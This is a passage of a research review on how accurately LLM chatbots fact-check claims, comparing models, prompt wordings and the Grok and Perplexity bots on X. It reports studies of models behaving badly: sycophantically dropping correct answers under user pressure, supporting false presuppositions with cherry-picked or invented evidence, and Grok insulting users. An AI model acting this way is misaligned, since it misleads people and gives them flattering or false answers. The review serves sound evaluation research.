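Few tests have covered models released in 2026 so far, and they measure narrower skills. On 10 October 2026, AlDahoul and Zaki sent 800 PolitiFact claims to seven commercial models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash (*From Leniency to Suspicion*, 2026). They mainly tested whether a poster's job affects the verdict, but they also recorded how well the models did when given only the claim.

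The researchers dropped Half True and Mostly False claims, which should have made the task easier. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of true claims and the share of false claims that a model gets right, so guessing scores 0.5. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored highest at 0.79, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored lowest at 0.62 and 0.63, and the other models fell in between.

The two weakest models labeled 68% to 70% of the true claims as false. Their overall scores imply that they correctly labeled more than 90% of the false ones. At these rates, if one post in twenty were false, only about one in fifteen of the posts they labeled false would actually be false.

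These scores probably understate what the same models can do in a chatbot. In the test, they couldn't search, had little or no time to reason and had to answer in one word. They also weren't told who had made each claim or when. One claim was that Connecticut's take on slot machines is "25 cents on the dollar", a figure that could change from year to year. On the other hand, the claims came from a collection published in 2018, so PolitiFact's verdicts could easily have been in the models' training data.

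The newest models can do extremely well when given the right evidence. In the competition with doctored tables and figures, Bao and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5 correctly judged both the genuine and the doctored version for 98% of the paired claims. The team improved the results by using the fact that each of these claims appeared twice, once with each version. Their software labelled whichever version got the higher score as genuine. For an earlier combination of models, this rule raised the share of pairs judged correctly from 72% to 93.5%. Fact-checkers can't use the rule on a single chart in a post, because they have no second version to compare it with.

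## How much verdicts vary between models and between wordings

Researchers can learn about models' reliability by comparing verdicts, even without knowing which are correct. If one model labels a claim "true" and another labels it "false", at least one is wrong or the labels are unclear. The same holds when one model changes its verdict because a user reworded the question. Agreement is weaker evidence of reliability, because models trained on similar text and searching the same web can make the same mistake.

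### Five models on the same claims

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Jordanov, Yordanov and Jordanova, 2026), a paper from the claim-checking company Lenz, compares five models on claims that people had submitted to the company. The August 2026 version covers Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research, all with web search. Each model wrote a few sentences of reasoning, chose one of five labels and rated its confidence from 1 to 10.

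Every model had a usable verdict for 997 of the original 1,000 claims. Claude Fable 5 failed to give a valid answer to 145 of the 1,000, and answers from Claude Opus 4.8 replaced most of these, so about one in seven of the verdicts listed for Fable 5 came from a different model.

| Largest gap between two models' verdicts | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| None, all five agreed | 37% |
| One label, such as True and Mostly True | 40% |
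| Two labels, such as True and Mixed | 12% |
| Three labels, such as True and Mostly False | 8% |
| True and False | 3% |

The models disagreed on 63% of the claims, usually by only one label. They were two or more labels apart on 23% of the claims, and only 34 claims received both a True and a False. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and here treats near misses as smaller disagreements, was 0.77. Krippendorff considers ratings dependable at 0.80 or above, and values between 0.667 and 0.80 sufficient for only tentative conclusions.

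The splits also limit how accurate the models can have been. If each claim has only one correct label, more than a fifth of the answers would be wrong even if the most popular label was always correct. Many of those errors would be small, but on the 11% of claims with a gap of three labels or more, at least one model must have chosen a label at least two away from the correct one.

Some of the disagreement arises because the models differ in how often they choose the middle labels. Sonar chose one of the three middle labels for 56% of the claims and Gemini for 16%, and the two gave the same label 49% of the time. Gemini and Grok, which both favoured True or False, matched on 76%. When at least three models chose True or False, all five did so about half the time, compared with between 5% and 11% of the time for the middle labels.

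Gemini rated the claim that slavery is illegal in every country True, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Sonar rated it False. The answer may depend on whether "illegal" means that no law permits slavery or that a law punishes it. The models also disagreed about a claim that the US Senate had approved a resolution halting hostilities against Iran, giving two verdicts of True, two of Mostly False and one of False. That split is harder to excuse, because whether the Senate approved the resolution is a matter of public record.

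Lenz has a commercial interest in showing that people shouldn't rely on a single chatbot, but it published its data and code and did not claim that its own verdicts were better.

### Criticism of the May version

Jordanov (2026) published an earlier version in May, using older models and the labels True, Mostly True, Misleading and False. The prompt didn't define the labels or allow any explanation. The models disagreed on 67% of the claims and were two or more labels apart on 34%, with an alpha of 0.64.

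Readers on the technology forum Hacker News objected to the labels. In kostaj's thread, *Disagreement among frontier LLMs on real-world fact-checks*, the programmer Simon Willison picked out the claim that all almonds are grown in California. Four models had called it False and Claude Opus 4.7 had called it Misleading, so they differed more over the label than over the facts. Another commenter pointed out that a statement can be both misleading and true, so the test partly measured what each model took "misleading" to mean.

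The August version defined each label in a few words, replaced Misleading with Mixed and Mostly False, and asked for reasoning before the verdict. It also used newer models and new claims, and gave all five models web search, which only two had in May. The share of claims that received both a True and a False verdict fell from 21% to 3%. The extra label explains some of that drop, since a model that would have answered False could now choose Mostly False. But only 11% of claims received verdicts at least as far apart as True and Mostly False, so the other changes probably helped too. Lenz made all these changes at once and warns against comparing the May and August results.

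Neither version can show whether a post's tone affects the verdict, because Lenz's software removes emotional language from a claim before the models receive it. In Jordanov's example, a user writes that Canadian authorities "are throwing Christians in jail for quoting the Bible!!!" The models would receive a neutral sentence that includes a date and concerns whether Canada had jailed people for doing so.

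### How confident the models say they are

In the August study, the five models rated their confidence 9 or 10 out of 10 for 76% of their answers. Average confidence ranged from 8.2 for Claude to 9.5 for Gemini. Gemini rated 24 answers 1 and all the rest 8 or higher. All 24 were plain verdicts of True or False. Gemini may have given a 1 when it found no evidence, because the prompt didn't offer "not enough information" as an option.

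Alpha for the confidence ratings was only 0.44, so a 9 from one model doesn't mean the same as a 9 from another. Still, the models disagreed more when at least one of them reported low confidence. Verdicts were two or more labels apart on 3% of the 451 claims that every model rated 9 or 10, compared with 54% of the 149 claims that at least one model rated 6 or lower.

Someone who asks a single chatbot sees only one of these ratings. The figures also don't show whether confident answers were correct, because nobody had established the right labels. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) reports that how well stated confidence tracks accuracy varies with the model, the wording of the prompt and the type of task.

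### Asking the same thing again

Lenz ran each claim only once per model, so some of the disagreement may be variation that a single model would show if given the same claim twice. Chatbot answers are usually generated partly at random, and a different word early in an answer can lead to a different verdict.

Ghafoor and colleagues gave models each of 84 false health claims three times. When given the full scientific study and detailed instructions, GPT-5 reached the same verdict all three times on 73% of the claims, and Qwen3-32B did so on 86%. Claude Opus 4.7 never changed its verdict on a claim, but it was the least accurate of the three. Users who check an answer by repeating the question may get the same wrong verdict each time.

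Changing the instructions had a much larger effect. The table shows how often each model correctly rejected the claims after reading the full study.

| Model | Short instructions | Detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 33% | 75% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20% | 45% |

GPT-5 answered "not enough information" 47% of the time with the short instructions and 10% of the time with the detailed ones. Since all the claims were false, the detailed instructions may just have made the models more likely to reject any claim.

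Small models are generally less consistent. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) found that models with 2 to 8 billion parameters rarely answered multiple-choice questions consistently. A large model can do much better on a narrow task. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether AI agents had admitted the gaps in 774 incomplete reviews. It judged each review eight times, and all eight verdicts matched for 91% of the reviews. But the prompt contained everything it needed, whereas a chatbot that searches the web may find different pages each time.

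Translation is another way of asking the same thing, and it too can change verdicts, as the test with Greek and Romanian claims showed.

### When the user states an opinion

Language models tend to move towards whatever answer the user appears to believe, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) measured this in 14 open models without web search, using 42,608 trivia and science questions with short, definite answers. They added a correct or an incorrect suggestion to each question in 21 different phrasings.

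All 14 models were more accurate with a correct suggestion and less accurate with an incorrect one. Averaged over nine subjects, incorrect suggestions made models abandon 20% of the answers they had got right on their own, and correct suggestions fixed 53% of the answers they had got wrong. Larger models gave up correct answers less often. All the models were easier to sway on sport, the arts and people's lives than on history or geography.

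Confident users had more influence than hesitant ones. Attributing a wrong answer to an unnamed expert lowered average accuracy by 16 points from a baseline of about 57%. Attributing an answer to ChatGPT had less effect than attributing it to other sources. Accuracy barely depended on whether users called themselves experts, said they would evaluate the response or asked the model not to let them down. It varied by at most two points between the phrasings of each kind.

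The largest effect came from a prompt containing "We think the answer is X" followed by a question about what "we" think. When X was wrong, accuracy dropped to 28%. This result is hard to interpret because X is literally the correct answer to that question. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the wording may have changed the task.

Sycophancy probably comes partly from the way developers train chatbots. People rate sample answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. If raters prefer answers that agree with them, the model learns to agree. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) cites recent work that attributes sycophancy to this training. Training models to be warm can also make them less accurate and more sycophantic, according to a paper in *Nature* by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher that *Pander Score* (2026) cites.

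But deference to the user is only part of the explanation. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), models often shifted towards an answer in the prompt even when nothing presented it as the user's belief. When an apparently reliable source contradicted the user, they agreed with the source more often than with the user. Models may give too much weight to whatever the prompt asserts. If so, a confidently worded post could shift the verdict in its favour even if the person who pastes it in has no opinion.

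### Asking instead of telling

*Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, compared how sycophantic models are when answering questions and statements. The researchers wrote 40 questions, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds, and turned each into ten statements of varying certainty. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered them all, and two LLMs scored the answers for sycophancy from 0 to 15.

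Answers to questions scored close to zero for sycophancy, while answers to statements scored about 3.6 points higher (24% of the scale). Among the statements, "I am convinced that..." led to the most sycophancy, followed by "I believe that..." and then the bare claim. GPT-4o was considerably more sycophantic than the two newer models.

Part of the gap between questions and statements comes from the scoring. The scoring counted excessive agreement and avoidance of disagreement, and a neutral question gives a model little to agree with. The topics also had no clear answers, so the scores don't measure factual errors.

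The same study found that having a model turn the user's statement into a question before answering reduced sycophancy more than telling it not to be sycophantic. This worked best when one model rewrote the statement and another received only the question. A fact-checking system could do the same when it rewrites a post as a claim, although the rewriting could also remove signs of sarcasm.

### Leading questions

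A question can also push a model towards an answer. A leading question takes a disputed claim for granted, as the questions based on satire in *Phare* did, and NPR and NewsGuard also compare neutral and leading questions in their audits of chatbots. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, used five strengths of assumption on about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge. Applied to the false claim about Harwick's drains, they would look roughly like this:

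| Strength | Prompt |
|---|---|
| Neutral | Has the council repaired every drain in Harwick? |
| Mild | I think the council has repaired every drain. Is that right? |
| Clear | What evidence shows that the council has repaired every drain? |
| Writing request | Write an article on how the council repaired every drain. |
| Writing demand | Write a report, with citations, proving that the council repaired every drain. |

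The December 2025 tests covered six models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Averaged over the five strengths of wording, models that reasoned before answering failed to challenge between 26% and 42% of the false claims. For the strongest wording, the range was 37% to 70%. The highest figures are weaker evidence about fact-checking than they seem, because the user asked for a one-sided report and the model wrote one. People who ask a chatbot about a viral post usually use wording closer to the first three prompts.

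Reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points but made the models more decisive, which lowered some models' accuracy on partly true claims. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, judged 26% of those claims correctly without reasoning and 8% with a medium amount. The researchers also read 240 responses in which one of two models supported a false claim. In 43% of these, the model picked favourable facts, left out contrary ones or misrepresented the evidence. About 12% contained invented evidence, nearly always in reply to one of the writing prompts.

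Web search doesn't necessarily solve this. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) gave models documents to read before they answered health questions. The models were least accurate when the question presupposed the wrong answer, and they often gave that answer even when the documents supported the right one.

A model can also answer one version of a question correctly and another incorrectly. *FramingQA* (2026) found this in nine open models by varying the wording of questions in fields such as law, medicine and finance while keeping the facts the same.

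Developers could make models check the assumptions in every question. But according to *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026), most real questions assume nothing false, and a model that checks assumptions badly gets worse at answering them. Many tests hide this false-alarm problem because false assumptions are far more common in them than in ordinary users' questions.

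### Rude, flattering and threatening prompts

Tone has a smaller effect than a stated opinion in most tests, though some models are sensitive to extreme tones. In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2026) began each of 570 exam-style questions with a remark in one of several tones, or with no remark for the neutral version, and ran each version ten times. The flattering remarks told the model it was never wrong, and the threatening ones included "I will destroy you".

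| Model | Neutral | Rude | Flattering | Threatening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 81.0% | 80.8% | 79.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4% | 90.3% | 89.8% | 90.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 70.9% | 72.5% | 60.5% | 64.2% |
| GPT-5 nano | 82.4% | 79.8% | 78.1% | 71.2% |

Flash-Lite and nano, the two small, cheap models, lost up to 11 points. The other two barely changed, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly better when the prompt included a threat. Ordinary rudeness changed results by less than three points for all four models.

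Other tests also found small effects. In *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o averaged 88.7% with polite prompts and 89.0% with rude ones. That difference was smaller than the gap between its best and worst runs in either tone. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) reports a slight disadvantage for very rude prompts, which did worse than neutral or very polite ones in 27 of 36 comparisons. Scores for GPT and Llama models varied with tone by around two or three points on subjects such as philosophy and law, while Gemini's were fairly stable.

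In all of these tests the rude remarks were about the model, and the questions stayed the same. An angry post about flooding is different, because the anger is part of the text the model has to check. The closest evidence on such posts is Lai's inconclusive test with celebrity gossip rewritten as sober news.

### Asking for a second look

Users who doubt a verdict often ask the model to check again, and their wording can affect the answer. Seo and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Laban and colleagues in which adding "Are you sure?" could make models reverse correct answers. The question offers no new evidence but suggests that the user disagrees. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* describes similar results from longer conversations, where models often accept a user's incorrect suggestion and then make further errors based on it.

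A request to check the facts independently seems to work better than an expression of doubt. *AfriSyCo* (2026) tested such a request on questions about African-language content, with a suggested answer included in the prompt. Across 1,415 cases, telling the model to work independently before answering made it about 17 percentage points less likely to give the suggested answer. Calling the suggestion "correct" rather than a "candidate" made the model about 31 points more likely to give it, in the 611 cases that passed an additional check of the model's ability. The instruction came before the model had answered, so the result doesn't show that it would improve a verdict the model had already given.

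## What Grok and Perplexity do when users on X ask for a fact-check

People on X ask for fact-checks in public, so researchers can collect real requests and answers instead of writing test questions. They have studied two bots, Grok and a reply bot from Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine. The collected requests and answers show who asks, what they ask about and how many people see the answer. They show less about accuracy, because nobody has worked out the correct verdict for most of the posts.

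### What people ask about

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. A September 2026 version, retitled *Fact-checking using AI*, has two more authors. Wack and Warren cite that version for a lower count of 1,555,275, or roughly 7,000 a day. Most requests were about politics, economics and current events.

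Fact-checks are still a minority of what users ask the bots for, though estimates of their share vary. *Grok in the Wild* (Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) sampled about 500 English conversations a day from August to November 2025 and found a larger share than the other two studies in the table.

| Study | Period in 2025 | What it covers | Share asking for a fact-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renault and colleagues | February to September | Grok and Perplexity, English requests | 7.6% |
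| Bobek and colleagues | March to May | Grok, all languages | 17.8% |
| Mei and colleagues | August to November | Grok, English | 21.7% |

Some of the difference comes from how the researchers sorted the requests. Bobek and colleagues assigned each request a single purpose, whereas Mei and colleagues allowed several, so they could count the same question as both a fact-check and a search for general information. How people used the chatbots may also have changed over the year.

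Wack and Warren studied 47,899 requests from January and February 2026, a 10% sample of those that contained one of four phrases, such as "is this true" or "factcheck this". In nearly 90% of the requests that Grok answered, the dispute was about a stated fact. Only 5% were about whether a picture or video was genuine, and slightly fewer were about whether a quote was real. The share for pictures and videos is probably too low, because the four phrases did not include "is this real?"

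### Who asks

People who ask Grok for fact-checks are much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse is true of Perplexity, according to Renault and colleagues. Both bots answer on X, so the politics of X's users as a whole can't explain the difference. People may be choosing the bot they expect to agree with them, or the brand they like.

Users from both parties ask more often about posts by Republicans, and both bots more often rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate. In other research, professional fact-checkers and panels of ordinary people have reached similar results. But users choose which posts to question, so these ratings don't show how accurate each party's posts are overall.

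Most people who call on Grok are established users with modest followings. In the 31,111 profiles that Mei and colleagues collected, the median user had 184 followers and had joined X almost four years earlier. Three quarters had posted more than 1,000 times.

Bobek and colleagues found that 76.8% of users asked Grok only once, while the most active 1% wrote 8.6% of the prompts. That first share is probably too high, because the researchers had only a sample of Grok's replies, and someone who asked five times might appear in it only once. One-time users asked for verification more often than repeat users did (20% of their prompts, compared with 15%), and repeat users argued more.

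### Whether they want an answer

"@grok is this true?" can be a sincere question, a joke or a way of mocking the person who posted. Someone who types it under a satirical headline, for example, may be joining in the joke. Wack and Warren had Claude Haiku 4.5 read each request alongside the post and judge what the user was doing. It classed 24.4% of the requests as rhetorical or as containing no real question.

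Other estimates are much lower, although they measure different things. Renault and colleagues excluded about 5% of the bots' answers as humorous, and Bobek and colleagues classed 9.9% of all prompts to Grok as humour, including requests such as "roast me".

The 24.4% probably overstates how many people were joking. It appears to cover the whole collection, but Wack and Warren based their main results on 36,675 requests, after dropping those about deleted posts and about replies to other posts. Claude judged 31,696 of these sincere, which leaves 13.6% that were not. About 60% of the dropped requests must then have been judged not sincere. Roughly half of the dropped requests were about deleted posts, and Claude had been told to group anything it couldn't classify with requests that had no question.

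Even the lower figure is uncertain, because users write "is this true?" both when they want to know and when they don't. Two human coders checked Claude's classifications of Grok's answers, but not its classifications of users' motives. People also find motives hard to judge. Mei and colleagues sorted conversations by hand and often disagreed about tone, for example about whether a user wanted information or something to use in an argument.

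Many users want Grok to support their side of an argument. Mei and colleagues had a model assign each conversation one of ten roles that Grok plays for users. In 19.4% of conversations, Grok was an "advocate" asked to support the user's side. In 12.2%, it was an "adversary" that the user argued with, and in only 11.2%, it was a "truth arbiter" asked to settle what was true. One user asked Grok to explain the saying "birds of a feather flock together", then asked how it applied to people named in Jeffrey Epstein's birthday book. Such a user may care about the facts and still word the question to get a particular answer.

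Experiments have shown that such wording can sway a model's answer, but Mei and colleagues saw little sycophancy from Grok. It often defended its answer when users objected, with phrases such as "I stand by the facts", and apologised when it acknowledged a mistake. The researchers formed this impression by reading about 1,000 conversations and didn't measure how often Grok gave in to users who were wrong.

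Grok tends to play along with people who bait it. *@GROKSET* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) covers 182,707 conversations from March to October 2025 and found that Grok rarely objected to provocation. When one user asked whether AI could drink, Grok said it had no body and offered to analyse cocktail recipes.

Grok also sometimes copies the user's tone. Software flagged 366 of its replies (0.09%) as toxic, mostly for swearing, and these tended to follow swearing by the user or a request to play a character. One reply called the user a "dipshit" while explaining, with dates, how the US Defense Department had removed and restored a web page. Such rudeness may put off a reader who wanted the facts, even when the answer is correct.

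### What Grok answers

Grok gave a clear verdict on most of the posts. Of the 24,439 posts with an answer in Wack and Warren's main sample, it called 40.0% true, 37.9% false and 20.0% a mixture, and declined to judge the rest. Of the posts it called either true or false, 51.4% were called true, as mentioned earlier. That share varied little by subject, from 49% for religion and identity to 58% for science and the environment.

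Wack and Warren conclude that people doubt accurate posts about as often as inaccurate ones, relying only on Grok's verdicts to determine which posts are accurate. This would be an important finding, since fact-checkers mostly write about false claims, but several of the paper's own results show that Grok's verdicts are not always reliable.

Grok sometimes contradicted itself, calling 233 posts true in one answer and false in another. That is only 1.2% of the posts with a clear verdict, but most of those posts had just one clear answer in the sample. There were 4,530 repeat answers, so at most 4,530 posts had more than one clear answer, and at least 5% of those received conflicting ones. New information may have justified some of these changes.

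Another comes from Community Notes. X displayed notes marking as misleading 152 posts that Grok had judged true and about 650 that it had judged false. If every note was right, Grok caught about 81% of these misleading posts. But the notes on the 152 posts didn't always contradict Grok. Claude Sonnet 5 read all 171 of them and found that 57% called the central claim false, while 37% accepted the claim or didn't address it and objected to something else, such as missing context. These figures don't show how often Grok wrongly called an accurate post false, because X doesn't display notes that confirm a post.

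Fewer than a third of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link, so readers can't easily check them. The sources it does cite are often respectable. *Who gets Grokked the most?* (Mantzarlis, 2026) notes that Grok relies on mainstream sources such as Wikipedia and Reuters, which Elon Musk has disparaged. It also draws on professional fact-checkers. *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (ASL19, 2026) describes accurate replies that cited the Iranian fact-checking group Factnameh, as well as other replies that failed to identify manipulated material.

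Mantzarlis advises people not to trust Grok's verdict on fast-moving news, but he uses the fact-check requests to find stories. He runs a public tracker of the posts that attract the most requests, because they may contain viral misinformation or a newsworthy claim. Wack and Warren's figures suggest that the number of requests is a weak sign of falsehood. Posts that Grok called false attracted more requests, but 46.9% of Grok's clear verdicts were still "true" when each request is counted separately.

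### How often the two bots agree

Renault and colleagues report that Grok and Perplexity gave the same verdict on 52.6% of the posts that both had rated. On 13.6%, one bot called the post true and the other called it false. On the remaining third, they differed less sharply, for example because one bot was uncertain.

Grok and Perplexity seem to agree much more in Wack and Warren's comparison. They gave Perplexity's Sonar model 600 of the requests, without Grok's answers, and asked whether the central claim of each post was accurate. Sonar agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones.

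The two results are closer than they look because those percentages leave out the posts that Grok called mixed and those that Perplexity couldn't settle. With these posts included and the verdicts weighted by how often Grok gives each one, the two systems agree on a little under 60% of posts and give opposite verdicts on about 12%. This is near the 2025 result, even though the researchers used different posts and asked Perplexity in a different way.

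Opposite verdicts were much rarer when Lenz compared five newer models, which split between True and False on 3% of claims. But Lenz gave its models self-contained claims. A bot on X has to work out what the post claims, so two bots may check different claims. On the original Harwick flood post, one bot could answer "true" about the budget while another answered "false" about the photograph.

### How often the bots agree with professionals

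The researchers tested the bots' accuracy by comparing their verdicts with professional fact-checkers' ratings of the same posts. The two versions of the paper give rather different results.

| | February 2026 version | September 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 100 | 188 |
| Grok agreed with a fact-checker | 54.5% | 57.9% |
| Fact-checkers agreed with each other | 64.0% | 59.3% |
| Gap | 9.5 points | 1.4 points |

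In the February version, Perplexity's bot agreed with the fact-checkers 57.7% of the time, and both bots agreed with them significantly less often than the fact-checkers agreed with one another. By September, Grok agreed with the fact-checkers almost as often as they agreed with one another. Grok improved by about three points, but the gap narrowed more because the fact-checkers agreed with one another less often on the larger set of posts. With samples this small, chance alone could move any of these percentages by several points.

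The 57.9% agreement rate is better than it looks, because professional fact-checkers agree with each other on only 59.3% of posts. Even a perfect checker would therefore disagree with them on many posts. Fact-checkers in the September version used three labels (true, false and uncertain), so guessing would match theirs about a third of the time.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose every post has one correct label, each fact-checker chooses it with probability p, and mistakes are independent and fall evenly on the other two labels. Two fact-checkers then agree with probability

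p² + (1 − p)² / 2

This equals 59.3% when p is about 75%, so a bot that was always right would agree with a fact-checker only about 75% of the time. Grok's 57.9% agreement would mean it was right on about 73% of posts, nearly as often as a single professional. If the February figures also used three labels, they would imply an accuracy of 65% for Grok and 79% for a professional.

The real accuracy could be quite different, because the fact-checkers' mistakes are not independent. A confusing post may mislead two fact-checkers in the same way, and their agreement then makes them look more accurate than they are. Some posts may also have no single correct label. If a post uses a true figure to imply something false, one checker could reasonably label it "true" and another "uncertain".

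The agreement rate also doesn't measure how serious the disagreements are. Two professionals who choose "false" and "uncertain" are closer than a professional who chooses "false" and a bot that answers "true", but both pairs count as disagreeing. If Grok's disagreements with professionals were complete reversals more often than the professionals' disagreements with each other, Grok would be a worse checker than the nearly equal percentages suggest.

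The comparison is also with individual fact-checkers, while PolitiFact uses panels of editors, who should catch some individual mistakes. So Grok can agree with one professional about as well as another professional does and still be less reliable than a published fact-check.

Wack and Warren attribute the 57.9% to Grok-3. According to Mei and colleagues, xAI opened Grok-4 to all users of X in August 2025, and the company has released newer models since. The result is therefore weak evidence of how accurate the bot is now.

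### The public bot and the model behind it

Developers can send questions to Grok without going through X by using an API, a connection that lets one program use another. In the February version, Renault and colleagues found that versions of Grok reached this way agreed with the fact-checkers more often than the public bot did. Their agreement with the fact-checkers did not differ significantly from the fact-checkers' agreement with each other, but with 100 posts the test could easily have missed a modest gap.

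There are several possible reasons. The public bot replies quickly and has to keep its verdict short. It also has to interpret a thread that may contain jokes and arguments, while a researcher can send a clear question with the post attached. The versions reached directly may have been newer. If they could search the web, they might also have found pages published after the public bot replied, including fact-checks of the same posts.

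Most researchers test models through an API, so people who tag Grok on X may get worse answers than its test scores suggest. The problem may affect other companies' bots too.

### Fast answers that few people see

Grok replies much faster than people do. In spring 2025, Bobek and colleagues measured a median wait of 2.68 minutes across all kinds of prompts. In early 2026, Wack and Warren found a median of 59 seconds for fact-checks, with half of the answers arriving between 45 and 75 seconds after the question.

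Mei and colleagues found that Grok replied to about 62% of the posts that mentioned it, though some posts may not have needed a reply. Wack and Warren add that X now limits replies to paying subscribers when demand is high. That could leave many people without an answer during a major news event, when false posts spread fastest.

Half of the requests for verification in Bobek and colleagues' data arrived more than six hours after the post, when many people had already seen it. Even a reply within a minute of the request can't reach readers who have moved on, though it helps the person who asked.

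Few people other than the person who asked see the reply. In the conversations that Mei and colleagues collected, the post that started the thread had a median of 39,304 views, while Grok's reply had a median of 20 after 48 hours. Three quarters of the replies had no likes. Bobek and colleagues found a similarly low median of 44 views. About half of the requests in the first study were deep in a thread, where a reader has to scroll through other replies to find the answer.

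Replies in Mei and colleagues' data averaged 147 views, far above the median, because a few reached many more people. These figures cover every kind of reply, and a fact-check of a viral post may get more views than a joke or a recipe. Users also sometimes quote Grok's earlier answers in new arguments, and the view count may not include people who read them there.

Migliarini and colleagues found that Grok's replies received an average of 38.8 likes, about fifty times the average of 0.78 in Mei and colleagues' data. The two teams presumably collected very different threads. Migliarini and colleagues acknowledge that their method may have favoured busy or controversial conversations, so their average is a poor guide to how many likes an ordinary reply gets.

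Migliarini and colleagues' comparison within threads is more useful because Grok and the people are replying in the same conversation. Grok's posts received an estimated 8.3% fewer likes and 37.5% fewer replies than people's posts. Migliarini and colleagues think users treat Grok as a tool to consult rather than a person to talk to. A short factual answer may also leave less to discuss, which would be good if it settled the question.

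### Posts with a Grok answer but no note

A Community Note appears directly under the post, so it can reach far more readers than one of Grok's replies, but most posts that people ask Grok about never get one.

Of the 69,157 posts in Bobek and colleagues' data, 4.9% had at least one note, whether or not X displayed it. Among posts that users had asked Grok to verify, 10.0% had a note, but only 2.2% had one that raters had found helpful and X could therefore display. Wack and Warren's main sample is limited to requests to fact-check posts that started a thread. Of these posts, 15.6% had a note, and X was displaying one on 3.3%.

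Popular posts were more likely to have a note. Posts with any note received 33.6% of the likes, and posts with a displayed note received 5.3%. Most likes therefore went to posts on which X displayed no note, although many of these posts may not have needed one.

Notes also took longer. Among posts that eventually displayed a note, only 5.7% did so before the first request to Grok in the sample, and the median note appeared 7.3 hours after that request. Someone deciding today whether to share a post can get an answer from Grok, but usually won't have a note to consult.

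Grok and Community Notes seem to work largely independently. Bobek and colleagues found that posts with more prompts to Grok were not significantly more likely to get a helpful note, after accounting for the posts' popularity, subject and other features. Volunteers may not notice the prompts, which are often buried in replies. Activity on Community Notes fell after Grok's launch, which suggests that Grok has drawn volunteers away from the whole programme, but comparing individual posts can't show whether it has. Renault and colleagues also saw fewer proposed notes after the launch and suspect that AI is replacing them, but Indicator reports that they don't claim to have shown cause and effect.

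### Notes that say a post is true

Grok can tell users that a post is true, but Community Notes can't show ordinary readers a note saying so. A note needs "Helpful" status to appear, and X's scoring software never gives that status to notes that class a post as not misleading. Wack and Warren confirmed this by reading the public code. Volunteers had written 2,981 such notes on the posts in their sample, 27.3% of the total, and X displayed none of them.

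X says it stopped giving these notes a status in March 2022 because raters often said that the post didn't need a note. It later restored every status except "Helpful". X says it plans to restore that one eventually, but is still studying the notes' quality and usefulness.

Wack and Warren argue that the rule leaves a need unmet, since a reader who wrongly doubts an accurate post is also misinformed. They point out that raters marked confirming notes helpful more often than critical ones (60.6% versus 50.0%). They suggest that X test showing confirming notes that meet the same standards of evidence and agreement.

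Their own data are a reason for caution. Volunteers wrote 1,046 notes confirming posts that Grok had judged true and 1,037 confirming posts that it had judged false. Raters were slightly more likely to mark the notes on the "false" posts helpful (62.2% against 58.6%). Either Grok was wrong about many of these posts, or volunteers were defending false ones. The ratings don't show which. X displays a note only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful, but these percentages count every vote equally, so a politician's supporters could easily give a high score to a note confirming that politician's claim.

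## Errors on images, video and breaking news

Chatbots struggle with pictures and very recent events largely because the facts they need are often not written down anywhere they can find. A model may describe the photograph of Harwick's flooded bus perfectly, down to the street sign, and still be unable to tell who took it, where or when. Nothing in the picture shows that it dates from 2019.

### Searching for a picture by describing it

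In 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University showed seven chatbots ten news photographs and asked whether each was real, who had taken it, where and when. Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* reports that only 14 of 280 answers gave the right place, date and photographer. GPT-5, the newest model in the test, got all three right just over a quarter of the time, so it probably accounts for most of the 14.

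News organisations had published all ten photographs, and a fact-checker could have found their details fairly quickly with a reverse image search, which compares a picture's colours, shapes and textures with those of pictures already online. The chatbots mostly described the picture in words and searched the web for that description, which may fit many other pictures. One model mistook a kitchen wrecked by the 2023 earthquake in Morocco for one in Ukraine because both had a partly collapsed ceiling. GPT-5 sometimes seemed to search with the picture itself, which partly explains its better score.

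A chatbot can identify a photograph from visual clues. Perplexity correctly identified a photograph of the 2024 floods in Valencia from a number plate, the style of the buildings and the muddy brown water. This was the only one of the ten photographs that it got completely right. Grok picked out many of the same clues but gave too much weight to a passer-by's "Venice Beach" T-shirt, and placed the flood in Venice, Italy.

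The chatbots identified places more often than dates, and dates more often than photographers. Dates were also harder than places in *M4FC* (2025), a collection of fact-checked images, where Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model, scored 45% on location and 30% on date. This makes sense, since a street may look the same for decades. But difficulty with dates is a problem for a fact-checker because people often pass off old footage as new.

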